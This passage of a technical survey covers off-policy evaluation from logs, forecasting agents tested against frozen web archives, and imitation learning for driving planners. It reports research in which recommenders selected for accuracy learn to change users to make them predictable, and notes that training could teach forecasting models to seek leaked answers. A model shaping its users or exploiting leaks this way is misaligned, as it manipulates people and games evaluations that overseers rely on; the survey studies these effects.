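The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many such logs, but one from a single log can be too high or too low. Each display contributes 10 with probability 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.008 and 0 otherwise, so the variance of a contribution is 100 × 0.008 − 0.08² = 0.794. The standard error, the typical size of the estimate's error, is √(0.794 / 10,000) = 0.0089. If the site instead displayed B to 10,000 live visitors, the standard error would be √(0.08 × 0.92 / 10,000) = 0.0027. The logged estimate has about 11 times the variance of the live one, so it needs about 11 times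 as many displays to be as precise.

| Share of 10,000 displays that show B | Standard error | Live displays of B with the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (live test) | 0.0027 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 0.0089 | about 930 |
| 1% | 0.028 | about 90 |
| 0% | no valid estimate | none |

At 1%, the estimate plus or minus two standard errors runs from about 2% to 14%, which is too wide a range to tell a poor ad from an excellent one. At 0%, no display in the log matches the new policy, so the formula returns a click rate of zero however good the ad is.

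In this example, the developer could get a slightly more precise estimate by dividing the clicks on B by the displays of B, which gives a standard error of 0.0086. This works because the site used the same probabilities for every visitor. The weights are needed when the probabilities differ between visitors, as they did for the kidney patients.

### Accepting some bias to reduce the variance

Unequal probabilities can also make the estimate very unstable. Suppose the site shows B 10% of the time to most visitors but only 0.1% of the time to one visitor in twenty, and B's click rate is 8% in both groups. One click from the small group counts as 1,000 clicks, which raises the estimate by ten percentage points in a log of 10,000 displays. Most logs of that size will contain no such click, but the few that do will give estimates that are far off, and the standard error rises to 0.022.

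Bottou and colleagues reduce the standard error by clipping, which sets any weight above a chosen limit to zero. This discards the displays that the old policy was least likely to make. In this example, a limit of 100 removes the small group from the estimate. The standard error falls back to 0.0087, but the estimate averages 7.6% instead of 8% because it omits the clicks from 5% of the visitors.

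The developer can bound this bias. The click rate in the missing 5% must lie between 0 and 100%, so, leaving sampling error aside, the true overall rate lies between 7.6% and 12.6%. Bottou and colleagues report this range separately from the sampling error because collecting more of the same data reduces the sampling error but not the range. The range narrows only if the site displays B more often to the visitors who rarely see it.

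Another approach, which Dudík and colleagues call the direct method, is to train a model on the log to predict clicks, then average its predictions for the items the new policy would display. These predictions vary much less from log to log than weighted clicks do. But the model may be badly wrong about items the old policy rarely displayed, and the method does not correct these errors.

Doubly robust estimation combines the model with the weights. If m(x, a) is the model's predicted click rate, the estimate is

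V = (1/n) × Σ { m(x, π(x)) + 1[a = π(x)] × (r − m(x, a)) / p(a | x) }.

The first term is the model's prediction for every visit. The second corrects that prediction using the visits on which the two policies agree, with larger weights for rarer displays. The corrections remove the model's bias on average if the propensities are right, even if the model is poor, and they average zero if the model is right, even if the propensities are wrong.

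When the predicted click rate and the assumed display rate are both somewhat wrong, the error in the doubly robust estimate depends on the product of the two errors. Suppose the model predicts a click rate of 6% for B when the true rate is 8%, and the developer believes that the site displayed B 10% of the time when it did so 9% of the time. On average, the direct method is then 2 percentage points too low, inverse propensity scoring is 0.8 points too low, and the doubly robust estimate is 0.2 points too low.

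The reduction in variance depends on how much of the outcome a model can predict. In the example with 10,000 displays, even a perfect model would lower the standard error only from 0.0089 to 0.0086, since most of the noise comes from whether the thousand people who saw B happened to click. Dudík and colleagues estimated the average number of visits to an internet portal from unrepresentative samples of its users, and the doubly robust method reduced the typical error by 13.6% on average compared with inverse propensity scoring.

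They found larger gains when they used the estimates to train a policy. They took standard classification datasets, in which every example has a known correct label, and for each one revealed only whether a randomly chosen label was right. On a dataset of handwritten digits, a classifier trained with inverse propensity scoring misclassified 64% of test examples, while one trained with doubly robust estimates misclassified 9%. On another dataset, the error rate fell only from 8.9% to 8.3%.

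### Comparing the estimates with live traffic

Bottou and colleagues tested these methods on Bing's advertising system. Bing ranks ads by the advertiser's bid multiplied by the predicted click rate. An ad must reach a minimum score, called the reserve, to appear above the search results, so a higher reserve means fewer ads there. The researchers multiplied the reserves by a random number on 22 million result pages over five weeks. The multiplier averaged 1, and 95% of the time it fell between 0.52 and 1.74.

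To estimate what would happen under a different setting, they weighted each page by the probability of its multiplier under the new setting divided by its probability under the old one. They checked the results against an equally large sample of live traffic on which they had lowered the reserves by about 18%. The number of ads above the results, the clicks and the revenue per page closely matched the estimates. Randomising the reserves slightly increased the number of ads above the results but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue. Exploration did little harm here, but a multiplier near 1 is much less risky than an untested ad or medical treatment.

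A visitor sees the ads but not the reserve, and many different reserves produce the same page. The researchers therefore calculated how likely each combination of ads was under the old and new settings, rather than how likely each multiplier was. This made the weights less extreme, so the same data gave accurate estimates for settings further from the ones they had tried.

Inverse propensity scoring in this form suits a policy that stays fixed. Some recommenders learn from every click, so their later choices depend on what they displayed earlier. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) evaluates such systems by replay, which *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010) had described more briefly. Replay needs a log in which the site chose each article at random. The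 evaluator has the new algorithm choose an article for each logged visit in turn. If the choice matches the article the site displayed, the evaluator tells the algorithm whether the visitor clicked and counts the visit towards its score. Otherwise, the evaluator discards the visit without updating the algorithm.

With K articles to choose from, each visit has a 1/K chance of a match, whatever the algorithm chooses. The matching visits are therefore a fair sample of all visits, and the estimate is unbiased, but only about one in K logged visits can be used. Li and colleagues had about 40 million events from ten days of Yahoo's front page, with about 20 articles available at any moment, so a single evaluation could use about two million. They replayed the policy that Yahoo was using for another group of users over the same ten days, and the estimated click rates were very close to the live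 ones, both for individual articles and for each day overall.

The match depended on counting consecutive views of the same article by one user as a single view, as Li and colleagues did. Users in the live group kept seeing the same top article, while users in the random group usually saw a different one each time, and people are probably less likely to click on an article they have already passed over. Without some such adjustment, replay would misjudge any policy that repeatedly shows people the same item, because clicks depend on what a person saw earlier as well as on the current display.

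*Learning to Allocate Incentives for Incentivized Advertising via Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a ByteDance system that relies on a model instead of weights. It is for apps that pay users a few cents to watch an ad, where the app has to offer the bonus before it knows how much the ad will earn. To score a new policy, the researchers take real requests from users held out of training and replace each logged bonus with the one the policy would offer. A model then predicts whether the user would accept, whether they would finish the ad, and how much revenue it would bring in.

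Live tests matched the scorer's ranking of the policies. At similar cost, a higher-ranked policy earned 8.0% more net profit per user than the one it replaced, and a later switch to a lower-ranked policy reduced profit by 6.6%. Two policies with similar scores showed no significant difference. The company ran these tests on its own system, and Zhao and colleagues warn that the scorer may share errors with the similar model they used to train the best policies, which could make those policies look better than they are.

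The scorer is also much less reliable for bonuses unlike those in the log. In one test, Zhao and colleagues trained it only on data from the middle of the range of bonuses the app had tried. Its average error in predicting revenue was 30% within that middle range and 99% outside it. With inverse propensity scoring, the missing data would have shown up as extreme weights or no matches, but a model produces a definite number even where data is missing.

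Keeping the logged requests fixed also leaves out a policy's effect on later requests. In these apps, a user who declines an offer gets no more offers for a while, so a policy that offers smaller bonuses would face fewer later requests, but the scorer still counts every logged one. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Simulating the later requests would introduce other errors, because their model of users became less accurate as errors compounded when it ran on its own predictions.

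### Reactions that a fixed log leaves out

Bottou and colleagues explicitly make the same restriction. They ask how the system would have performed under a different setting if neither users nor advertisers had reacted to the change. Their log measures how the ads on a page affect clicks on that page. But people who see a page full of irrelevant ads may learn to ignore ads or switch to another search engine, and advertisers may change their bids when their returns change. These effects build up over many pages and may take weeks to become measurable.

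Scoring a policy on fixed visits ignores how it would change the people who visit later. This keeps a policy from scoring better by gradually making its users easier to please, but it also means that driving users away doesn't lower its score. Bottou and colleagues therefore recommend tracking other measures, such as how relevant human judges find the ads. They also propose a way to estimate how advertisers would adjust their bids after a very small change to the system. They say similar experiments could measure how users respond, but they had not yet carried out that programme in full.

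### How selection can reward changing the users

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) simulated what can happen when recommenders predict the behaviour of users they have changed. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change in an algorithm's data caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. A recommender that predicts clicks can become more accurate by making better predictions or by making its users more predictable.

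Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives, and a small neural network predicts which type of article they will click on and places one type at the top of the page. The user then clicks according to their interests. Users of that type become more interested in the type of article at the top, and they become more or less likely to return depending on how much it appealed to them. The researchers based these two rules on evidence that people find repeated claims more believable and on people's tendency to seek out material that matches their existing views.

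Ordinary training adjusts each network only to predict the current click. The researchers trained 20 networks in parallel, each with its own copy of the user population. In half of the trials, they added an outer loop called population-based training, which every ten steps replaced the least accurate fifth of the networks with copies of the most accurate fifth.

The outer loop made the networks more accurate, and sooner. It also made the mix of users and their interests change faster, and made the interests change more overall. At the same level of accuracy, the outer loop was associated with larger changes in the users for networks above 60% accuracy and smaller changes for those below, perhaps because only fairly accurate networks can benefit from changing their users.

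Let A(θ, u) be the accuracy of a network with parameters θ on a user population u. A training step changes θ to improve A(θ, u) for the current users, without accounting for how the recommendation will change u. But when the outer loop compares networks at the tenth step, each network's users are partly the result of its own nine earlier recommendations. If two networks were equally good at predicting the original users, but one has made its users more predictable, that network now has the higher accuracy and the outer loop copies it, even if neither network plans ahead.

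A simpler test isolates the effect. A model guesses two random numbers, each with an average of zero, and is scored by squared error, so guessing zero for both minimizes its expected error in the current round. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. Guessing just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected error in the current round and removes all uncertainty about the first number in the next. Models trained in the ordinary way kept guessing close to zero, but those trained with population-based training and a large population often learned to guess above 0.5.

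An outer loop isn't always necessary. In another test, a version of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns more in the current round, but cooperating raises the reward in the next. An agent that learned only from immediate rewards, with no outer loop, still learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. It usually repeated its last move, so it tended to cooperate in rounds where its previous cooperation had already raised the reward. Krueger and colleagues chose the starting conditions to make this possible, and with ordinary ones the agent always learned to defect.

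They also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves the models between copies of the environment so that when one model changes its surroundings, another benefits. It worked well in both of the simpler tests, but had no significant effect on how fast or how far users changed on the simulated news site. The researchers think this is because the user populations in the copies become different, so the best predictions for one copy no longer suit another.

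These results show that a selection procedure can reward a recommender for changing its users even when the individual training steps do not. They do not show how large the effect is on real sites, because Krueger and colleagues built the simulation so that recommendations change users, and users changed even without the outer loop. The procedure resembles ordinary practice, though. A company that tests several recommenders on separate groups of users for a month and keeps the most accurate one is also running an outer loop. If it scored all the candidates on the same logged visits instead, no candidate could gain from having changed its users.

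### The old recommender's influence in the log

A new policy scored on logged visits cannot influence who visits or what they like, but the old policy's influence remains. Bottou and colleagues note that decisions about which ads to place affect the data available for training later models. Random displays and accurate propensities correct for how the old policy chose an item for each visitor, but not for how its earlier choices affected who came back.

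Suppose a news site starts with equal numbers of readers who prefer science and readers who prefer scandal. After its recommender has favoured scandal for a year, many of the science readers have left, and they make up only a fifth of the audience.

| | Click rate among science readers | Click rate among scandal readers | Average at the start | Average a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science story | 10% | 4% | 7% | 5.2% |
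| Scandal story | 2% | 10% | 6% | 8.4% |

Science stories would have drawn more clicks from the original readers. In a log from the end of the year, scandal stories draw more, even if the site chose the logged stories at random. That estimate is right for the readers who remain, but the old recommender influenced who stayed. If repeated exposure had also made some of them more interested in scandal, the log would record that interest as an ordinary preference.

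A new policy trained on this log will favour scandal. Training didn't reward it for driving readers away, but once the site uses it, more science readers may leave, and the next log will be skewed even further towards scandal. Hospitals face a similar loop when they refit risk scores on patients whom doctors treated because of earlier scores.

How a site randomises affects how much of this influence its log contains. Bottou and colleagues randomised individual page views regardless of the visitor, so the people in their data had mostly used the ordinary version of Bing. Yahoo assigned users to its random group by browser cookie, so they kept seeing random articles until their cookie changed. If a site kept such a group for months, its log would contain less of the old recommender's influence. But those users would get worse recommendations the whole time, and the ones who minded most might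 leave, which would again change whose clicks the log contains.

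## Forecasting agents that search a frozen copy of the web

A forecasting agent is a language model that searches the web, reads some of the pages it finds, perhaps searches again, and then gives a probability. When a developer tests the agent on a question that has already resolved, today's web contains the outcome, so the agent has to search the web as it stood on the cutoff date.

What a search returns depends on the query, Q, and on the state of the web, W. An agent working on the cutoff date, t, would have received

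S(Q, W(t)),

the search engine's results for that query on that day's web. A developer who runs the test at a later date, T, has to reproduce what the pages said at time t, the order in which the search engine listed them, and the results for any query the agent might think of. So far, every method gives up at least one of these.

### What date filters let through

The easiest method is to search today's web, W(T), and keep only results dated before t. In the audit by El Lahib and colleagues, DuckDuckGo's date filter let through major later information for 81% of questions and the answer itself for 55%. The figures for Google were 71% and 41%. About a third of the pages from each engine contained something from after the cutoff. On Google, this share was 46% for questions opened in 2021 and 27% for those opened in 2025, probably because older pages have had more time to change.

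Later information got past the filters in several ways. One question asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a database of missile launches that first appeared in 2017 but had been updated through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article with a list of related articles that included one about a launch in December 2023. Some pages carry the wrong date, such as one that gave its last update as 2020 but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. An omission can also reveal the answer, as when a CNN timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 and listed no war.

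In the same study's forecasting test, the model's mean Brier score was 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with leaky ones. On these questions, clean pages barely improved the forecasts, and nearly all the apparent benefit of search came from leaks.

That test used only questions for which some page revealed the answer. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) ran a test closer to ordinary use. In September 2026, they recorded what commercial search services returned for open questions from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi. After the questions settled, they repeated two of the original queries for each of 60 questions, using each service's filter to exclude pages published after the original search. Gemini 3.8 Flash then made forecasts from each set of results.

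| Search results | Questions whose outcome the results all but state | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Tavily, recorded before the outcome | 10% | 0.224 |
| Tavily, filtered by date afterwards | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, filtered by date afterwards | 92% | 0.080 |
| Serper, filtered by date afterwards | 43% | 0.194 |

The first figure is above zero because some outcomes were effectively public already, such as a review score that had passed the threshold in the question, and because the language model that judged the results wrongly flagged some of them. Exa's filter removed pages with a later date but passed pages with no date, which made up 61% of the results it let through. Rejecting undated pages would solve that problem but exclude most documents, since only 36.8% of those in the original recording had a publication date.

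Comparing forecasts with market prices is another way to detect leaks. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) let agents search stored pages during engineering tasks. To check the search service, they had a model forecast 150 resolved Polymarket questions. The model scored level with the market price at each question's cutoff when it used results from the snapshot, but it beat the market by 0.052 in Brier score when results were filtered only by publication date. That is about twice the 0.025 that Turtel and colleagues gained by training their model in 2025.

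A developer can supplement the date filter with a second filter that reads the search results. In *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), a separate language model compares each result with the cutoff date before it reaches the forecaster. The checker has no access to the question or the answer. Four forecasting models each answered 300 resolved questions by choosing from lists of options. On a 100-point scale, they scored 41 to 45 without search, 72 to 73 with the date filter alone, and 56 to 61 with both filters.

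The smallest difference between the two search conditions, 12.65 points, was larger than the 11-point range across all 27 model configurations in the main comparison. Using the date filter alone also hid differences between models. The four models finished within 1.5 points of each other, compared with almost 5 points when both filters were used.

Leakage doesn't explain the whole difference, because the checker also removed legitimate material, such as schedules of future events. It kept only 40–43% of the results. In a separate audit of 10,000 results that had passed both filters, Ma and colleagues found facts from after the cutoff in 137.

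### Storing pages before the outcome exists

Bench to the Future (FutureSearch, 2025) and its successor, BTF-2 (2026), use web pages collected in advance. According to *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026), BTF-2's developers crawl the web for each question while it is still open, so the stored pages can't contain the outcome. When an agent searches, a tool called RetroSearch sends the query to live Google, removes every result that isn't in the store, and keeps the rest in Google's order.

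The search therefore returns page contents from W(t) in an order that comes from W(T). Suppose eight little-known politicians were competing to lead a party in January, and one of them won in June. Every stored page dates from January, but a search in July may rank pages about the winner first because people have linked to them since. An agent that reads only the top results will then see more about the winner than it would have seen in January.

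El Lahib and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both note that the developers acknowledge this possible leak. Cole and colleagues found signs of the same effect in their own search service. It slightly favoured research papers and software packages that became prominent after the cutoff, about as much as live search did. With live ranking, the same query can also return different results in different runs.

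Wang and colleagues avoid both problems by ranking documents using only information from their archive. Their benchmark, FABench, contains 287 questions, asked as of July 1, 2026. The archive holds about 20.1 million English news pages captured between September 2025 and that date by Common Crawl, an organisation that continually copies parts of the web. It also holds the last version of 684 Wikipedia articles from before the cutoff.

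The archive's search tool first finds documents with BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents higher the more often they contain the query's words, with rare words counting more. Whether a word is rare depends on the collection, so Wang and colleagues count words only in documents from before the cutoff. If they counted later documents too, a name that became famous in August would count as common, and the ranking would change. The ranking uses nothing published after July 1, and the same query always returns the same results, though the order isn't the one Google would have shown that day.

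Common Crawl collects news regardless of what anyone later wants to forecast. Wang and colleagues can therefore build a test for any past date their news archive covers, while a crawl made for particular questions has to begin before they resolve. The Wikipedia articles, however, have to be chosen again for each new set of questions, because they cover the people, organisations and topics named in the questions and their sources.

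*HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) uses a Reddit archive instead of news. The archive contains 18.3 million posts and comments from 20 forums between January 2024 and January 2026. The stored copies stay the same even if someone later edits or deletes the originals. Each question has its own cutoff, and the database withholds documents created after it. Search ranks posts by how similar their meaning is to the query's, so attention a post attracted later doesn't raise its rank.

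FutureSim, by several of the researchers who built OpenForesight, replays news in chronological order over a single period to test how an agent adapts as events unfold. Ye and colleagues point out that Hindcast instead gives each market its own cutoff and compares the agent's forecast with the market price at that moment.

### Recording the search itself

ForecastGym stores the results of searches made while the questions were still open. Every two days for two weeks, a language model wrote up to four queries for each of 150 questions. One query was for the source that would settle the question, one for the latest news, one for how often similar events happen, and one for reasons the likely outcome might not occur.

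Tao and colleagues sent these queries to four search services, with up to two follow-up queries to a service if its results left gaps. Serper returns Google's results, Exa searches its own index by meaning, and Tavily and Parallel supply page text or excerpts to language models. The recording contains 131,542 results in 614 sets, each covering one question on one collection date. After the questions settle, an agent reads one service's results in chronological order and gives a forecast at each date.

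This reproduces S(Q, W(t)) for the recorded queries, including the order of the results, because the service ran the search at time t. It doesn't rely on the dates pages carry, which helps because 6.7% of the dated documents had dates later than the day of capture. Many were previews of sports matches that carried the date of the match, and their publishers would later replace them with the result.

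| System | Stored material | What sets the order of results | Queries the agent can make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench to the Future and BTF-2 | Pages crawled in advance | Live Google search | Any |
| FABench's archive | 20.1 million news pages and 684 Wikipedia articles | The words in documents from before the cutoff | Any |
| Hindcast | 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments | Similarity in meaning to the query | Any |
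| ForecastGym | 131,542 search results | The search service, on the day of capture | None beyond those recorded |

Capturing search results is cheap. ForecastGym's 14,377 requests cost about $130, or less than a dollar per question. Wang and colleagues also let agents search the live web in their standard setting, and reviewing those pages cost about $1,200 across all their runs. The records of the agents' research take up more than 100 gigabytes. Ye and colleagues don't give a price, but they report that a search of Hindcast typically takes 0.14 to 0.84 seconds, depending on how many months of posts the cutoff allows.

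### Checking a live search against an archive

In FABench's standard setting, half of the places in each list of search results are reserved for archived documents and half for live web pages. A language model reviews each live page before the agent can read it. The reviewer withholds the whole page if it contains information from after the cutoff or if its timing is unclear, but lets through forecasts and plans published before the cutoff. Withheld pages leave their places empty. In runs that used only the web, the reviewer withheld 16.0% of 302,561 pages.

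Like the checker in OracleProto, this reviewer receives neither the question nor the answer. Another system, Agentic Time Machine, gives its filter the answer. Wang and colleagues report that this filter withheld a forecast of an award nomination, published two days before the announcement, because the forecast matched the outcome. Removing correct forecasts distorts the evidence, and an agent might learn to infer the outcome from what is missing.

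Running the same agents with and without the live pages shows how much those pages matter. Wang and colleagues report a transformed Brier score. The results below, for four of their eight models, are converted back to ordinary Brier scores (lower is better).

| Model | No search | Archive only | Reviewed web only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.209 | 0.180 | 0.174 | 0.173 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.189 | 0.181 | 0.181 |
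| Kimi K3 | 0.236 | 0.190 | 0.178 | 0.183 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.247 | 0.245 | 0.241 | 0.233 |

The archive alone provided about four-fifths of the average improvement. Every document in it predates the cutoff, so none of that improvement came from later news. The reviewed web beat the archive by at most about 0.012 for any model. Leaks could explain some of that difference, but so could useful pages missing from the archive.

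Models that read more pages improved more. Kimi K3 was one of the two that read and gained the most, while Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score without search but read less than one page per question and gained much less. But on an earlier set of 232 questions posed as of March 1, when agents could make fewer searches, two of three models scored slightly worse with the archive than without it.

The comparison with prediction markets is less clear. On 54 FABench questions that matched Polymarket contracts, the best three agents scored slightly better than the market. In ForecastGym, every model scored worse than the market, with final Brier scores of 0.208 to 0.244 compared with the market's 0.176.

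Some of FABench's markets may have been easier to match because few people traded in them. Of the 33 questions it took directly from Polymarket, half had a total trading volume of about $10,400 or less. FABench's agents could also choose their own searches, while ForecastGym's had to use results that someone else had requested.

### Searches nobody anticipated

An archive with its own search tool can respond to any query, but it may not contain anything useful. In FABench, adding the live web helped most on questions about technology, health and culture. Many of these are about whether a company will release a product on time, a regulator will approve a drug or a film will open as planned. The best evidence is often on the company's or regulator's website, which a news archive may not include. On finance and economics questions, the archive alone helped about as much as the archive plus the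 live web, probably because newspapers cover scheduled data releases closely.

ForecastGym is more limited because its record, like a click log, contains only the results of actions someone took at the time. Using it to judge how well an agent searches would therefore introduce off-policy bias. Tao and colleagues use it to compare how models interpret the same evidence, and say that testing new ways of searching requires collecting new results.

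Forecasts depend heavily on which searches the agents run. Tao and colleagues examined 111 forecasting points where the models trailed the market by more than 0.1 in Brier score. For each one, a language model that knew the outcome looked for a fact that could have improved the forecast. It attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the agents hadn't seen as to misreading what they had. Usually another search service had returned the missing fact, or the model writing the queries had never searched for it. Knowing the outcome may have made some of these facts look more decisive than they would have at the time.

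Some information wasn't on the pages that search services cover. Before one album came out, every service returned projections of at most 46,000 first-week sales units, while the market gave a 99% chance of more than 50,000. The album reached 61,000. Traders may have been watching sales trackers or streaming counts that the agents couldn't see.

Changing the search service moved Gemini 3.8 Flash's final Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the 0.027 gap between the best and worst of the four models that Tao and colleagues ranked. On average, four in five of the web addresses found for a question at a given time each appeared in only one service's results.

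Hindcast's results also depend on what people discuss on Reddit. Access to the archive improved the Brier scores of eight out of nine models. Qwen3-32B had the largest relative gain, with its score falling from 0.234 to 0.179. Reddit helped with sports and awards, where people discussed concrete facts before the event. It hurt on entertainment questions, most of which asked whether a particular song would top the US music charts. Nearly all resolved "no", and models without the archive usually predicted that. Agents with access found posts by excited fans and overestimated the chance that the song would reach number one.

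The average gain probably overstates how useful Reddit would be on other questions, because Ye and colleagues kept only markets for which a separate model found strong evidence in the archive for the side that later won. A similar selection problem affects other resolved questions.

Developers also remove some information on purpose. FABench blocks 14 prediction-market websites, and ForecastGym hides the market price so that agents can't copy it. A deployed agent could look up the price. When Tao and colleagues showed prices to Gemini in a simulated trading experiment, its Brier score improved by 0.018. Hiding prices makes the test better at measuring the agent's own reasoning, but less accurate at measuring how well it would forecast in use.

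### An archive that grows old

The web changes quickly while a question is open. In ForecastGym, the second round of searches normally ran two days after the first, and 71% of the addresses it returned were new. A question accumulated 374 different addresses on average over its life, compared with 133 in a single round. A snapshot from one day can therefore test a forecast made on that day, but not how well an agent updates its forecast as news arrives.

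Replaying several snapshots can reveal mistakes that replaying only one would not. Before Norway's central bank announced its September interest-rate decision, all four of ForecastGym's ranked models kept notes that stressed weaker inflation. They carried this interpretation from one forecast to the next and lowered their probability of a rate rise while the market's probability increased. The bank then raised rates. Across all questions, keeping notes made forecasts steadier, and rereading all the earlier evidence took about twice as much input without improving scores.

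A frozen archive also becomes out of date for newer questions. Hindcast is meant to give an agent everything up to the day before a market closes, but its archive ends on January 31, 2026, and many of its markets closed later. For half of all its markets, the cutoff is at least 23 days before the close. Ye and colleagues expect to keep testing new models on markets that resolve after the models are released. Unless they also add newer Reddit posts, agents will have to forecast those markets from increasingly old information.

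Ma and colleagues point out that snapshot tests also need new questions and new crawls whenever a new model's training text extends past the dates of the old ones. ForecastGym evaluates a model only on questions that opened after the model's release, so it needs new searches for each generation of models. FABench can reuse the same procedure later if Common Crawl has captured enough news. Ma and colleagues avoid new crawls by filtering live search, but some leaks remain.

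### Evaluation so far, and what training would need

Developers have so far reported using these systems only to evaluate agents, though Wang and colleagues propose training as a future use for FABench. Ye and colleagues call Hindcast an evaluation testbed, and other researchers describe Bench to the Future, BTF-2 and FutureSim as ways to evaluate forecasters. ForecastGym, OracleProto and OWE-Bench are benchmarks, but in OWE-Bench forecasting was only a side test of the search tool.

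Afifi and colleagues let the model use filtered live search when training on resolved questions. The other training runs on resolved questions gave the model fixed research. FutureWorld trains on live questions, which avoids old web pages but means waiting for each outcome. A searchable archive would let a model practise its own searches and receive a score immediately.

The current question sets are small for that purpose. FABench has 287 questions, Hindcast has 216 and ForecastGym has 150, while the training runs used between about 2,100 and more than 100,000. Automatic question writing could supply more, as it already does for FABench.

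Speed could also be a problem. Wang and colleagues completed 584 forecasts in one six-hour period, and tool calls and waiting took up 83% of the forecasts' combined time. At that pace, eight forecasts for each of 10,000 questions would take about 34 days. Running more agents at once would shorten this, and searching an archive should be faster if no live pages have to be downloaded and reviewed.

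Leaks would do more damage in training than in evaluation. GRPO compares several forecasts of the same question, so if a search made for one forecast returns a page that reveals the answer, that forecast will usually score better than the others. The update then makes similar searches more likely, and the model can learn to look for leaks even if they are rare. FABench's archive and Hindcast are safer for training than filtered live search, because they return only documents from before the cutoff and don't use later popularity to rank them.

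## Driving planners scored against recorded traffic

What a car's cameras show next depends on where the car has just driven, whereas a stored web page is the same whatever an agent did before opening it. A recording of a drive contains only the views from the human driver's route, so a developer who tests a planner on it has to decide what happens when the planner departs from that route.

A planner is a program that takes in the scene around a car and outputs the path the car should follow over the next few seconds. Most learned planners are trained to predict where the human driver went.

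### Three ways to score a planned path

Open-loop scoring measures the distance between the planner's path and the human's. It's a form of logged scoring with full feedback.

In log replay, a simulated car follows the planner's path while other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score depends on whether the car hits anything, stays on the road, makes progress and drives smoothly. In reactive closed-loop simulation, the other cars respond to the planner's car. Researchers often call log replay closed-loop too if the planner keeps replanning as its car moves.

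Suppose the human driver let a gap in traffic go by, and the planner pulls into it. Open-loop scoring counts the difference as an error. Log replay keeps the car behind at its recorded speed and checks for a collision. In a reactive simulation, the car behind may brake.

The reactive cars usually follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a rule more than twenty years old that sets a car's acceleration to

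a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²].

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the car in front and s* the gap it tries to keep. The developer chooses the acceleration limit a and the exponent δ. If another car cuts in and leaves only half the desired gap, the last term becomes 4 and the car brakes at more than 3a.

### Why small errors compound

A planner that imitates an expert learns from the situations the expert met. One mistake can take the car somewhere the expert never was, where the planner has had no training and is more likely to make another mistake. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the expected cost can grow with the square of the episode's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound as

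J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

J(π) is the planner's expected total cost over T steps, and J(π*) is the expert's. Each step costs between 0 and 1. ε is the planner's average rate of mistakes in situations the expert encounters.

The square comes from the worst case, in which the planner makes all its mistakes at the first step and never recovers. Since ε is an average over T steps, the probability of a mistake at the first step can be as high as Tε. The mistake then adds cost at all T steps, so the expected extra cost is T × Tε, or T²ε. Ross and Bagnell constructed a problem in which this happens, so nobody can tighten the bound without further assumptions.

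*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a simpler illustration, in which the chance of a mistake is the same at every step, ε. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and a planner that never recovers then loses the remaining T − t + 1 of its T steps. The table applies this to a planner that acts ten times a second and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake at each step.

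| Length of episode | Steps lost if each mistake costs one step | Steps lost if the planner never recovers | Bound, T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds (40 steps) | 0.04 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 8 seconds (80 steps) | 0.08 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| 15 seconds (150 steps) | 0.15 | 10.8 | 22.5 |

Lengthening the episode from four to eight seconds doubles the number of steps lost if mistakes stay isolated, but roughly quadruples it if the planner never recovers from a mistake.

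The loss grows more slowly if the planner learns to recover. Ross and colleagues let the learner drive, ask the expert what to do in each situation it reaches, and retrain it on the answers. If an expert who took over after a mistake could limit the resulting loss to u, the extra loss is at most uTε, where ε is now the mistake rate in the situations the learner reaches. With u = 5 and the same mistake rate, a 15-second episode loses at most 0.75 steps. A recording doesn't contain these answers, because its driver never reached those situations.

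Researchers have since disagreed about how bad the problem is when the learner has no expert to ask. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that the learner's shortfall relative to the expert grows at most in proportion to the episode length T if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the learner uses one policy throughout, and training rewards the logarithm of the probability the learner gives to the expert's action. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the relative shortfall did not grow with longer episodes.

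Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, object that such results require the imitator to match the expert more closely than is possible for a continuous quantity such as a steering angle, though it is possible for a choice among separate moves. They construct systems in which a smooth, deterministic imitator's error grows exponentially with the length of the episode, even though the systems damp out disturbances. The walking robot also has continuous controls, so this worst case does not arise in every such task. In simulations, Simchowitz and colleagues reduced the error by having the imitator commit to four or eight actions at a time. They also prove that simple imitation avoids the worst growth if the expert's data is varied enough.

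### Similar errors, different driving

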